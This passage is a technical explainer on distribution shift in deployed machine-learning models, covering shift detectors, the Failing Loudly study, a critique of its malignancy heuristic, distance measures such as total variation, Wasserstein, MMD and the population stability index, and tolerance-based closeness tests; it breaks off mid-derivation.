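# After a distribution shift is detected: measuring its size and judging its harm

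## What does a shift detector tell you, and what does it leave open?

Builders train a machine-learning model on labelled examples, such as photographs of skin lesions, each paired with a doctor's diagnosis, until it can produce the diagnosis from the photograph. They then measure its accuracy on labelled examples they held back. The model will be as accurate in use only if the new photographs resemble the ones its builders used. In statistical terms, the test examples and the examples in use must be independent draws from the same probability distribution.

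The data a model receives in use often differ from the data it was trained on, for example because a clinic buys a new camera or begins to treat a different group of patients. Such a change is called distribution shift. The training and validation data come from the source distribution, written p, and the data in use come from the target distribution, written q. Shift is easy to miss because a model returns an answer to any correctly formatted input. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton point out in *Failing Loudly* (2018) that ordinary programs often stop with an error message when they receive unexpected input, whereas the first sign of trouble with a model may be a customer complaint.

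True labels would show directly whether accuracy had fallen. Once a model is in use, though, they tend to arrive late or never, because people use models to predict what they don't already know. Most shift detectors therefore compare the inputs in a labelled sample from the source with those in an unlabelled sample from the target.

### Three kinds of shift

Write x for the input and y for the label. The distribution of the pairs factors in two ways:

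p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

The usual classification of shifts depends on which factor changes and which stays fixed.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, so q(x) differs from p(x), but the distribution of labels given an input, p(y | x), stays the same. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) describes a skin-lesion model whose patients vary in age during the day. One hour's photographs may come mostly from elderly patients, but the probability of each diagnosis for a given lesion on a given patient doesn't change.

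In label shift, the classes change in frequency, so that q(y) differs from p(y), while the inputs within each class, p(x | y), stay the same. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt, 2021) gives the example of pneumonia. Outbreaks are seasonal, so more of the patients have the disease in some months than in others, but the disease looks the same. Label shift also changes the probability that a patient with a given X-ray has the disease. Suppose a certain shadow on an X-ray is eight times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with the shadow has about a 30% probability of having it. If 20% of patients have pneumonia, that probability rises to about 67%. A model trained on data from the quiet months will therefore understate the risk during an outbreak.

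In concept shift, the relation between input and label changes in a way that a change in class frequencies can't explain. A model that predicts loan repayment could face this after a recession, when applicants may have the same incomes, debts and jobs on paper as the previous year's applicants, but fewer of them repay.

Actual shifts often combine these types. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt mention web surveys, which under-represent people with limited internet access, so that both the inputs and the labels in the sample differ from those in the population. The classification is still useful because it helps clarify what can be learned from unlabelled data. Covariate shift changes the distribution of the inputs by definition, and label shift nearly always changes it too, but concept shift may not. If the loan applications look exactly as they did last year, the lender cannot detect a concept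 shift by comparing them, however many unlabelled applications it collects. Cobb and Van Looveren call such a shift unidentifiable.

### What a rejection means

The standard tool for comparing two samples is a two-sample test. It assesses the evidence against the null hypothesis that both samples come from the same distribution, here p(x) = q(x).

For a single number, such as a patient's age, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. For every value z, compute the share of source patients aged z or less, F_s(z), and the share of target patients aged z or less, F_t(z). The test statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

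S = sup_z | F_s(z) − F_t(z) |

Even two random samples from the same population will show some gap, so the next step is to determine how large a gap chance alone produces. This can be calculated from statistical theory for the KS test and estimated with a permutation test for other statistics. A permutation test pools the two samples, splits the pool at random into two groups of the original sizes, recomputes the statistic, and repeats the split and calculation many times. The p-value is the share of random splits with a gap at least as large as the observed one. If the p-value falls below a level fixed in advance, usually 0.05, the test rejects the null hypothesis and the detector raises an alarm.

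A rejection supports only the conclusion that the two input distributions differ in some way. If they were the same, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one comparison in twenty. The p-value doesn't measure how far apart the distributions are, because even a tiny difference gives a p-value close to zero when the samples are large enough. The test also doesn't use labels, so it doesn't show whether accuracy has changed.

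An alarm can thus be correct but useless. Cobb and Van Looveren give the example of a model that classifies photographs of animals taken by day and by night. Its source data contain both, but a batch taken at night contains only night photographs. A strict test of equality therefore fires every night, and the alarm would look the same if something unexpected had also changed. At Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*) ran detectors over a table of 137.5 million rows. A KS test on each column raised the alarm for every stretch of the data, whether or not they had injected a change into it. This happened because some columns behaved like row identifiers, and their values differed between the reference and current samples because of how the team had drawn them. On Adult Income, a standard table of census records, Nguyen, Bergström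 and colleagues (2026, *When to Trust a PFN*) saw several widely used detectors fire in every trial on a shift under which the model's accuracy rose by 9.4 percentage points.

### The pipeline of *Failing Loudly*

Two-sample tests are old and work well for single numbers, but images are harder because general-purpose tests lose power as the number of values per example grows. A small grey image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values, and a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072. In 2018 nobody had established which method to use on such data. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, at the Technical University of Munich and Carnegie Mellon University, compared the candidates in a paper first posted that year and presented in its final version at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, in 2019.

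Their procedure first reduces each image to a short list of numbers, then runs a two-sample test on the lists. For the reduction they tried principal components analysis (a standard statistical compression method), random projections, and autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. Each of these methods reduced an image to 32 numbers. They also tried using the outputs of the model whose safety is in question. A classifier for ten kinds of object returns ten probabilities for each image, and one can compare those probabilities between source and target. An earlier result of Lipton, Wang and Smola justifies this under label shift. If the classifier's pattern of errors meets a condition that can be checked on source data, any change in the class frequencies changes the distribution of its predictions.

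They had two main options for the test itself. One runs a KS test on each of the K numbers separately and combines the results with the Bonferroni correction, which reports a shift only if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/K. The correction limits false alarms when a detector runs many tests at once, but it makes the detector somewhat less sensitive. The other option, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares all K numbers jointly. It adds the average similarity between pairs of source examples to the average similarity between pairs of target examples, then subtracts twice the average similarity between a source example and a target example. If the two samples come from the same distribution, the result is close to zero.

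Another method, the domain classifier, combines reduction and test by learning to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. The user splits both samples in half, trains the classifier on the first halves, and tests it on the second. If source and target do not differ, and there are equal numbers of each, the classifier will be right about half the time. If it does significantly better than that, source and target differ. However, half of the scarce target data goes into training, and, as Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt note, each new batch of target data requires a new classifier. Unlike the other tests, which only compare whole samples, this method also scores each input by how much it looks like target data. Rabanser and colleagues used these scores to find the examples most confidently assigned to the target, which they called the most anomalous samples, and showed them to the user to illustrate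 what had changed.

Any reduction loses information. Many different images map to the same short list, so a shift can in principle leave the short lists unchanged. The paper acknowledges this but conjectures that such shifts are very rare when no adversary designs them.

### What the detectors found

The main experiments used two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The researchers changed the test data in controlled ways: they added random noise, rotated, shifted and zoomed the images, removed part of one class, or altered pixels adversarially to make a classifier err. They applied each change to 10%, 50% or all of the images and gave the detectors between 10 and 10,000 target examples.

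The best method overall ran separate KS tests on the classifier's output probabilities. The authors were surprised that it did well even on shifts other than label shifts, where the theory does not support it, and that the separate tests beat the joint MMD test despite the conservative correction. The domain classifier needed much more data. In an early version of the paper, it flagged 10% of the simulated shifts with 100 target examples, compared with 49% for the tests on output probabilities. With 10,000 examples, the rates were 66% and 72%.

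How many examples a detector needs depends heavily on how large the shift is. In the published results, the best method flagged 54% of large shifts from 20 target examples, so a monitor with that many examples misses nearly half of them. The method first flagged more than half of medium shifts at 500 examples, and more than half of small shifts at 10,000. The paper describes any rate above one half as better than chance. That is a slightly odd standard, because a test at the 5% level flags only about 5% of unshifted samples, and 54% is far above that.

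Eight years later, Pullu and colleagues rebuilt the KS and MMD tests and reproduced the published detection rates to within 0.03 to 0.05 on average. The ranking of the methods is less certain for data other than images. On 21 tabular datasets, Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt found that plain KS tests on the raw columns and the domain classifier were among the most accurate simple detectors. They also showed that the method based on a classifier's outputs loses power as the classifier gets worse, which is when monitoring matters most.

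Two of the alarms in *Failing Loudly* matter more for later work than any of the rates. The first was on COIL-100, a collection of photographs of objects taken from many angles. The paper split the collection by viewing angle, so the target showed sides of the objects that the source did not. The detectors correctly flagged the difference, but the classifier still recognised the objects about as well as before.

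The second alarm was unplanned. It came from a check on MNIST with its original division into training and test images, which researchers had used for two decades on the assumption that both parts came from the same distribution. The detectors rejected that assumption. Many of the images that the domain classifier singled out showed the digit 6. A direct comparison of the two sets of sixes gave a smallest p-value of 2.7 · 10⁻¹⁰, well below the threshold of 6.3 · 10⁻⁵ set by the correction for 784 pixels. The training sixes lean slightly to the right, and the test sixes are rounder and better centred. Despite the overwhelming evidence for this shift, it had no visible effect on accuracy, and models trained on the training images classify the test images well.

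The best method often missed the simulated adversarial changes, which are designed to make a classifier fail. In the early version's figures, it flagged only 10% of them with 100 examples and 45% with 10,000.

### A heuristic for malignancy

The early version of the paper left the matter there. It asked when a shift harms a given model and listed the question among the open problems. The version that went to NeurIPS attempted an answer. It called a shift malignant if it damages predictive performance and benign if its effect is negligible, and it proposed a way to tell the two apart with the help of the domain classifier:

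1. Train a domain classifier on half of the source inputs and half of the target inputs.
2. Confirm on the other halves that it beats guessing by a significant margin.
3. Rank the target examples by how confidently the domain classifier assigns them to the target.
4. Obtain the true labels of the examples at the top of the ranking.
5. Run the original model on those same examples and compute its accuracy. If it falls below a threshold that the user has chosen, treat the shift as malignant.

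The reasoning is that if a shift does damage, the damage ought to be visible where the target data look least like the source.

Step 4 requires what the authors call a labelling function, some person or process that returns the correct label on request. They admit that this is a strong assumption and that labelling every example in use would be too expensive, but they argue that a few labels are enough. In their experiments, a good approximation of the target accuracy needed two to three orders of magnitude fewer labelled examples than the full target sample. For 10,000 target images, that means between 10 and 100 labels. With 10 labels, the measured accuracy can move only in steps of ten points, which can reveal a collapse but hardly a gradual decline.

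In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Failing Loudly* (2019), the reviewers preferred the comparison of detectors to the parts on characterising shifts and testing whether they are malignant. The first reviewer thought those parts should have been the main contribution but found them vague and undeveloped. The second called them "too preliminary" and asked for the implicit assumptions and the failure cases. The second reviewer also disputed a sentence that presented the domain classifier's accuracy as a worst-case bound on the model's accuracy under the shift. That sentence was in the submitted manuscript but does not appear in the published text. According to the meta-review, the remaining objection was the lack of any comparison with methods outside two-sample testing, but the paper was good enough for a poster without one.

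### Where the heuristic goes wrong

The failure cases that the reviewer asked for are not hard to build. Suppose that a camera fault corrupts 10% of the images in use. On those the model's accuracy is 40%. On the rest it is 95%, as it was on the source data. The true target accuracy is

0.10 · 40% + 0.90 · 95% = 89.5%

which is 5.5 points below the source figure. A user who tolerates a loss of ten points would count this shift as benign.

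Now apply the heuristic, and grant it a perfect domain classifier. With equal numbers of source and target examples, the best possible score for an input x is

s(x) = q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

which is the probability that x came from the target. Corrupted images never occur in the source, so their score is 1. Ordinary images are slightly rarer in the target than in the source, at 0.9 times the frequency, and their score is 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47. Every corrupted image therefore ranks above every ordinary one. Out of 1,000 target images, 100 are corrupted, and the accuracy that the user measures depends on how far down the ranking the labelling goes:

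| Images labelled, from the top of the ranking | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 | 40% |
| 200 | 67.5% |
| 500 | 84% |
| 1,000 (all) | 89.5% |

With the small label budgets that make the method attractive, the heuristic gives an accuracy of 40%, which makes the shift look catastrophic. The user gets the true figure only after labelling all the target data. A better domain classifier would not help, since this one is already ideal. The heuristic measures accuracy on the newest-looking part of the target data, but the user needs accuracy on all of it. The two agree when the shift affects every image alike. For example, both would be 40% if the fault corrupted every image. The gap between them grows as the affected share shrinks.

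In the heuristic's favour, a hospital may well want to know that a model is 40% accurate on one image in ten, because those patients get a wrong diagnosis more often than a right one, whatever the average accuracy. But the result describes a subgroup, so the user also needs to know the subgroup's size before drawing any conclusion about the model as a whole.

The opposite error is worse because the harm goes unnoticed. Suppose a software update prints a small logo in the corner of 20% of the target images, with no effect on the model. At the same time, an old camera is failing, and the share of blurred images rises from 6% in the source data to 30% in the target data. The model's accuracy is 40% on blurred images and 95% on all others, so its overall accuracy drops from 91.7% to 78.5%.

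No image in the source carries the logo, so the images that have it score 1. Blurred images do occur in the source, and score 0.30/0.36, or about 0.83. The top fifth of the ranking is therefore all images with a harmless logo. The user labels a hundred of them, measures an accuracy of about 95%, and concludes that the model is doing better than before. The domain classifier correctly found what best separates target from source, but it wasn't trained on the model's errors, so a conspicuous change can hide a damaging one. This is also why accuracy on the most anomalous examples is not a worst-case bound.

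The procedure doesn't work for concept shift. In the loan example, the domain classifier can do no better than guess, so step 2 fails and no one requests any labels.

### How large, how harmful, what changed

The early version of *Failing Loudly* aims to detect a shift from as few examples as possible, quantify it and characterise it, but acknowledges that it deals mainly with detection. Its experiments can sort shifts into small, medium and large because the shifts were produced deliberately, with a known amount of noise. Someone who encounters a shift in use doesn't have that information, and needs a measure of how far q is from p that does not depend on the number of examples received.

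Whether a shift is harmful depends on the model, since the same change in the data can make one model much less accurate and leave another unaffected. The malignancy heuristic does take the model's errors into account, but in the wrong proportions. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) later addressed harm directly in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. Their alarm responds to a drop in accuracy and does not test whether the data have shifted.

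A list of anomalous images gives a clue to what changed, but a person has to work out the rest. The domain classifier returned a set of sixes, and the researchers had to inspect them and plot the average training six against the average test six to see that one of the two leans to the right.

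## How is the size of a shift measured?

A p-value depends on both the size of a shift and the number of examples. To separate the two, suppose that a model uses the result of a blood test, rescaled so that source patients have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their results follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), written N(0,1). Target patients' results follow N(0.5,1), so the whole curve has moved up by half a standard deviation.

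The KS statistic for these two distributions is 0.197. Their cumulative curves are furthest apart at a result of 0.25, with 59.9% of source patients and 40.1% of target patients below it. Now suppose that a sample from each side shows exactly this gap. With n source and m target examples, the p-value is approximately

2 · exp(−2 · S² · nm / (n + m))

For the same shift, the p-value is 0.04 with 100 examples in each sample, just under the usual limit of 0.05, and about 2 · 10⁻¹⁷ with 1,000 in each.

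A small p-value can also come from a tiny shift. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a lender whose customers were 50% men when it built its model and 50.5% men at a later review. With 100,000 customers in each sample, the KS test gives a p-value of 0.0015. This is stronger evidence of a shift than the earlier p-value of 0.04, even though the gap is about one fortieth the size.

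A monitor therefore needs to report a distance between p and q as well as a p-value. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) calls this distance "drift magnitude" but doesn't prescribe a formula, because the appropriate one may vary by domain.

### Comparing probabilities

Total variation distance adds up the differences between the two probability densities:

TV(p, q) = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx

Total variation also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to the same event. In the example, that event is a result above 0.25, and the difference is 0.197. Total variation has no units and runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that don't overlap. One minus total variation is the overlap of the two curves, which is 0.803 here. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest that banks use the overlap because staff can explain it to people who have never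 heard of a p-value.

Total variation also determines the best accuracy a domain classifier can reach. With equal numbers of source and target examples, this is (1 + TV)/2, or 59.9% in the example. Another common score is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the classifier scores a random target example above a random source example. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the best classifier here reaches 0.638. This connection is useful for data such as photographs, because a classifier can be trained without knowing their density. A trained classifier is usually worse than the best possible one, so its accuracy on new examples tends to understate total variation.

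The KS statistic is computed only from events of the form "the result is at most z", so it can't exceed total variation. The two are equal in the example because the bell curves cross only once. If the curve instead grew wider around the same centre, the KS statistic would be half the total variation. The KS statistic also requires values that have an order. The channel through which a customer applies for credit (branch, online, phone or marketing call), mentioned by du Pisanie and colleagues, has no order.

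Once the curves no longer overlap, neither measure reflects how much farther the values have moved. A shift from N(0,1) to N(10,1) scores almost exactly 1 on both, and so does a shift from N(0,1) to N(100,1).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over target examples, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities:

KL(q‖p) = ∫ q(x) · ln( q(x) / p(x) ) dx

In the example, the divergence is 0.125 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 0.18 bits with base-2 logarithms. In *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, Lecestre (2026) points out a weakness of the divergence, which is that it is infinite if the first distribution puts any probability where the second has none. A harmless logo that appears on 20% of the target images but on no source images makes it infinite.

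KL divergence also doesn't add up as a distance should. The move from N(0,1) to N(0.5,1) measures 0.125 nats, and so does the next move, to N(1,1), but the whole move measures 0.5 nats, twice the sum of its parts. *Characterizing Concept Drift* rejects such behaviour as implausible and uses the Hellinger distance H instead:

H²(p, q) = ½ ∫ ( √p(x) − √q(x) )² dx

This is symmetric, never exceeds 1, and comes to 0.175 in the example.

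### Comparing values

The Wasserstein distance takes account of how far values move. Imagine the source distribution as a heap of earth that someone must reshape into the target. The distance is the average length of the journey per grain, under the most economical plan. For a single feature, it equals the area between the two cumulative curves, whereas the KS statistic is the largest vertical gap between them:

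W(p, q) = ∫ |F_p(z) − F_q(z)| dz

The Wasserstein distance is measured in the units of the feature, and in the example it is 0.5 standard deviations. If one standard deviation of the blood test is 20 milligrams per decilitre, the shift is 10 milligrams per decilitre, and a doctor can judge whether that is a lot. But the distance is an average, so it doesn't show how many patients' results changed. If 1% of patients' results moved by 50 standard deviations and the rest stayed the same, the Wasserstein distance would again be 0.5, but total variation would be at most 0.01.

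For inputs with many values, the Fréchet distance keeps only the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of each distribution, and compares those:

d² = ‖μ_p − μ_q‖² + tr( Σ_p + Σ_q − 2(Σ_p Σ_q)^½ )

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Researchers mostly use this distance to compare generated images with real ones, after a neural network has turned each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes its content. In the blood-test example, the spread hasn't changed, so only the first term is nonzero, and d² is 0.25. The distance depends only on means and covariances. If the blood test began to return only −1 and +1, equally often, the mean would still be 0 and the standard deviation 1, so the Fréchet distance from N(0,1) would be zero, while total variation would be 1.

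Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the joint test in *Failing Loudly*, also serves as a distance. If x and x′ are two independent source examples, and y and y′ two independent target examples, then

MMD²(p, q) = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 · E k(x, y)

where E is the average and k, the kernel, gives the similarity of two examples. A common kernel is exp(−(x − y)²/2σ²), in which the bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. In the example, MMD² is 0.047 with a bandwidth of 1 and 0.009 with a bandwidth of 5, so its size means little unless the kernel is stated alongside.

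With commonly used kernels, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, but some differences barely raise it. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared batches of ordinary images with batches of adversarially altered ones. The classifier's internal features varied markedly more in the altered batches, but the MMD values of the two kinds of batch overlapped substantially.

| Measure | Value in the example | Range or unit | What it can miss |
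|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.197 | 0 to 1 | how far values moved |
| KS statistic | 0.197 | 0 to 1 | how far values moved; part of a change in spread |
| Best domain classifier, accuracy | 59.9% | 50% to 100% | how far values moved |
| Best domain classifier, AUC | 0.638 | 0.5 to 1 | how far values moved |
| KL divergence | 0.125 nats | 0 to infinity | which values are close to each other |
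| Hellinger distance | 0.175 | 0 to 1 | which values are close to each other |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.5 | the feature's own unit | whether many values moved a little or a few moved far |
| Fréchet distance, squared | 0.25 | the feature's unit, squared | everything except means and covariances |
| MMD², bandwidth 1 | 0.047 | 0 to 2 | differences much finer or coarser than the bandwidth |

### The population stability index

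Banks have measured shift for decades, because their regulators require that current borrowers resemble the ones on whose records a bank built its credit model. Their usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). The bank sorts customers into groups, such as ten bands of credit score, and compares the share of source customers in each group j, p_j, with the share of current customers, q_j:

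PSI = Σ_j (q_j − p_j) · ln( q_j / p_j )

The population stability index (PSI) groups values into bins and adds the KL divergence from source to target to the KL divergence from target to source. A PSI below 0.1 is usually taken to need no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 to need investigation, and a higher one to mean that the model may need rebuilding.

Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues trace the name "population stability index" and its cut-offs to Lewis in *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023). They report that Lewis introduced both in 1994 without formulating a statistical hypothesis or linking the cut-offs to a defined amount of change. Yurdakul also objects, in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (2018), that banks apply the cut-offs without considering the rates of false alarms and missed shifts.

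In the blood-test example, the PSI depends heavily on the grouping. Without groups, it is 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25, exactly at the upper cut-off. With ten groups of equal size in the source, it falls to 0.24, and with two groups to 0.15, so the same shift can lead to a rebuild or only an investigation. Tom (2022), in *Measures Of Population Stability and Instability*, adds that the PSI ignores the order of the groups. If all income bands start out the same size, moving 5% of customers from the lowest band to the next one up gives the same PSI as moving them to the highest.

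The PSI also becomes infinite if a group occurs in one sample but not in the other, as du Pisanie and colleagues note. Potgieter and colleagues analyse a version that leaves out groups with no current customers. This keeps the PSI finite, but a group that disappears completely adds nothing to it.

The most serious criticism of the PSI is that it can be large in small samples even when nothing has changed. If there is no shift and the bank knows the source shares exactly, the PSI of n current customers in B groups averages about (B − 1)/n. For 50 customers in ten groups, that is 0.18, well inside the range where investigation is recommended. In a simulation by Potgieter and colleagues, 23.6% of such samples had a PSI above 0.25 without any shift. With 500 customers, almost none did. Some business portfolios have fewer than 100 borrowers.

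Potgieter and colleagues also fault the index for missing real shifts. When they simulated a shift with a true value of 0.1, only 0.03% of samples of 500 customers in ten groups exceeded 0.25, the cut-off for rebuilding a model. This complaint is weaker, because a true value of 0.1 is at the bottom of the range that calls for investigation, and a bank that follows the rule should seldom rebuild its model for a shift that small. If 0.1 is already too large a shift, the problem is with the cut-off and not the index.

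du Pisanie and colleagues propose an effect size, which divides the change in each group's share by the standard deviation that membership of the group has in the source, √(p_j(1 − p_j)), and takes a weighted average. The formula does not contain the sample size. The move from 50% to 50.5% men scores 0.01 whether the bank has a thousand customers or a million. They recommend treating a score above 0.1 as practically significant, but they base this on simulated credit data, so a new rule of thumb has replaced the old one.

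### How much distance appears without a shift

Most estimates of distance are above zero even when nothing has changed. Without a shift, the KS statistic averages about 0.12 with 100 examples in each sample and about 0.04 with 1,000. A measured value of 0.12 could therefore be noise in the smaller samples, but would be clear evidence of a shift in the larger ones.

To estimate how much distance chance alone produces, the user splits the source data at random into two sets, computes the distance between them, and repeats this many times. For grouped data, du Pisanie and colleagues simulate the second set from the source shares. The two sets must be as large as the two samples to be compared, because smaller samples give larger distances.

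MMD is a partial exception. Its usual estimator leaves out the comparison of each example with itself and averages zero when there is no shift, so individual estimates can be negative. But the estimates are still noisy. In the *USAD* experiments, an MMD test detected 91% of adversarial batches of 100 images, 78% of batches of 50 and 59% of batches of 20. A domain classifier's accuracy is also uncertain. If the accuracy is 59.9% on 100 new examples, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%, which corresponds to a total variation between almost zero and 0.39.

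These problems grow with the number of features. Total variation, KL divergence and Hellinger distance require density estimates, and dividing each of ten features into ten intervals creates ten billion cells to fill. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) cites a survey of distance measures that recommends the Hellinger distance for single features or low-dimensional data. The survey found that Wasserstein distance and MMD work with many features but become impractical on large datasets.

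A program can finish calculating the size of a shift and still return a poor estimate. The error of a Wasserstein estimate shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of features, so halving the error with ten features takes about a thousand times as much data. Kernel tests such as MMD scale poorly with the number of examples, so Rabanser and colleagues ran them on at most 1,000 target images.

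### What the number refers to

Most monitoring teams therefore compress each input before measuring, and the distance they get applies only to the compressed version. Suppose the model in the blood-test example only checks whether the result exceeds 0. The share of patients above that line rises from 50% to 69%, so the total variation of the model's outputs is 0.191. If the model instead checks whether the result exceeds 3, the same change in patients raises the share from 0.1% to 0.6%, and the total variation is only 0.005.

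Applying a fixed transformation to the inputs cannot increase total variation or KL divergence, so the distance measured on embeddings or model outputs is never larger than the distance measured on raw pixels. The pixel-level distance is seldom the most informative, though, because moving every photograph sideways by one pixel changes nearly all the pixel values but nothing a person would notice. Embeddings are less sensitive to such changes, but they depend on the network and what it learned to represent. Model outputs reflect only changes that affect the model's answers. This makes them the most relevant of the three to harm, but they can miss a change in the population that the user would want to know about.

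Wasserstein and Fréchet distances have no upper limit. If one network's embeddings are ten times as large as another's, its Wasserstein distances will be ten times as large too.

The measured size of a shift also depends on the number of features. *Understanding Concept Drift* (2017) points out that total variation and Hellinger distance never fall when features are added. Suppose each column in a table shifts from N(0,1) to N(0.5,1), and the columns are independent. Total variation is 0.197 for one column, 0.57 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred, although each column has shifted by the same amount. A total variation of 0.5 is therefore a very large shift in a single feature, but in a wide table it could result from many slight shifts.

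Even distances with the same name can differ in scale. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) defines total variation without the factor of one half, which changes the example's value from 0.197 to 0.395. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) describes a Hellinger distance that has a maximum of √2 instead of 1, which changes the example's value from 0.175 to 0.248. MMD values are even harder to compare, because many users set the bandwidth from the data. Rabanser and colleagues set it to the median distance between examples in the two samples combined, so each comparison had its own scale.

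The size of a shift is most informative when compared with other sizes computed with the same measure, representation and sample size, such as last month's value or a baseline between two samples of source data. It describes the change in the inputs as a whole. Estimating separate sizes for covariate, label and concept shift requires further assumptions.

### Testing against a tolerated size

Once a user has chosen a measure d, a test can take account of size. Distribution closeness testing, which comes from theoretical computer science, replaces the null hypothesis p = q with one that allows for a tolerance ε:

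H₀: d(p, q) ≤ ε  against  H₁: d(p, q) > ε

The Wasserstein distance between two normal distributions of equal spread is the difference between their means. For example, a hospital might tolerate a shift of 0.4 in the blood test and find that the sample means differ by 0.5. With 100 patients in each sample, the standard error of that difference is 0.14, so a true shift of 0.4 could easily have produced it, and the p-value is about 0.24. With 1,000 patients in each sample, the p-value is about 0.01, and the test rejects the hypothesis that the true shift is within the tolerance. If the hospital tolerated a shift of 0.6, an observed difference of 0.5 would not lead to rejection at any sample size.

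Early closeness tests dealt with distributions over a finite list of values, which makes them hard to apply to images. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, published in its final form at the ICML conference in 2026, extend the idea to complex data by means of MMD. They first explain why the standard permutation test no longer works. Shuffling examples between the samples is legitimate if both come from the same distribution, but under the new null hypothesis the distributions may differ, and shuffling would erase a difference that the user has agreed to tolerate. The test therefore relies on a large-sample approximation. It assumes the worst case, a true distance of exactly ε, and rejects if the estimate from m examples a side exceeds

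ε + z · σ̂ / √m

where σ̂/√m is the estimate's standard error and z is 1.645 for a 5% error rate. Such an approximation isn't readily available for total variation.

Zhou and colleagues also modify MMD. They constructed pairs of distributions with identical MMD and found that a test on 50 examples distinguished some pairs much more easily than others. The easier pairs had large norms, which means that examples from the same distribution closely resembled each other. Their norm-adaptive version, NAMMD, gives such pairs a larger value:

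NAMMD = MMD² / (4K − E k(x, x′) − E k(y, y′))

K is the kernel's maximum, and the result lies between 0 and 1. For the blood test, with bandwidth 1, the result is 0.017. In trials on five datasets where the true distance was just above the tolerance, the NAMMD test rejected in 95.5% of cases on average at a tolerance of 0.3, compared with 92.8% for plain MMD. At a tolerance of 0.1, the rates were 97.6% and 97.3%. These gains are modest, and the paper proves an advantage only under a condition on the norms.

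The motivation for the change is also debatable. A p-value reflects the noise in an estimate as well as the distance, and Zhou and colleagues themselves link the differing p-values to changes in the standard deviation of the MMD estimate. NAMMD depends on the distributions and not on sample size, but it seems to measure how easily one can tell them apart from a sample, which is not quite the same as how far apart they are.

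When samples are small, the test can easily miss a shift larger than the tolerance, so Zhou and colleagues are too generous in reading a failure to reject as "within tolerance". With 20 patients in each sample and a tolerance of 0.4, the test fails to reject about two times in three when the true shift is 0.8. Showing that a shift is small requires reversing the hypotheses, so that the user must prove that the distance is below the tolerance. Regulators require the same kind of proof from a manufacturer who claims that a generic drug is equivalent to the original.

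The procedure of Potgieter and colleagues for credit portfolios limits both false alarms and missed shifts. They call a population δ-resemblant if no group's share has moved by more than δ, and set a second, larger tolerance Mδ, for example twice δ. The test statistic is the sum of (q_j − p_j)²/p_j over the groups. The result is red if the statistic is higher than a shift within δ would plausibly produce, green if it is lower than one would expect if every group had moved by Mδ, and amber if it is in between. With the settings they used on bank data, a portfolio in which every group has moved by Mδ gets a green result about 10% of the time.

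### Choosing the tolerance

Every such test needs a tolerance, ε, and there is no accepted way to choose it. *Testing for Causal Fairness* (2025), which applies the same pair of hypotheses to fairness, assumes ε has been set in advance.

Zhou and colleagues suggest setting ε from a reference pair, two datasets whose difference the user already knows to be acceptable. If a model trained on one image collection works well on another, ε is the measured distance between them. In one experiment, the reference was CIFAR-10 with adversarial changes of up to 4/255 of the brightness range per pixel, and the team tested changes from 1/255 to 10/255 against it, using 1,500 images. Without a reference pair, they suggest adding noise to the source data and setting ε from the strongest noise that still seems negligible for the application. Both methods assume that a different shift of the same size would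 be equally acceptable, which depends on whether distance predicts loss of accuracy.

Potgieter and colleagues recommend setting the tolerance δ as a multiple of the sampling error of a group's share, so it shrinks as the portfolio grows. With their settings, the tolerated change in each group's share is 4 percentage points for a bank with 50 borrowers in five equal groups, and 0.15 points for a bank with 10,000 borrowers in 20 equal groups. Most of this difference comes from the number of borrowers, and the rest comes from the number of groups. The rule keeps the statistical approximation valid, but it makes the tolerated change depend on the sample size again, which the method was meant to avoid.

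They also derive a bound that could relate the tolerance, δ, to its effect on defaults. A shift within δ can change the portfolio's expected default rate by at most δ times the sum of the groups' default rates. With five groups whose default rates are 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%, and a δ of 4 points, the change is at most 1.24 points. A bank that knows how large a rise in defaults it can withstand could use the bound to choose δ. But the bound assumes that borrowers within each group still default as often as before, and the bank can't verify that until their loans have been repaid or have defaulted.

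## Does a larger shift do more harm?

A tolerance on distance makes sense only if larger shifts reduce a model's accuracy more. They often do, but a shift of a given size can also leave accuracy unchanged or raise it, depending on where the model makes its mistakes.

### The exact change in error

Write e_p(x) for the model's error rate on source examples with input x, and e_q(x) for its error rate on target examples with the same input. If the model misdiagnoses 10% of the source patients who have a certain test result, e_p is 0.1 at that result. The overall error is the average over all inputs, which is ∫ p(x) e_p(x) dx on the source and ∫ q(x) e_q(x) dx on the target. To compare the two, add and subtract ∫ q(x) e_p(x) dx, the error the model would have if the inputs changed but the labels for each input did not. This gives

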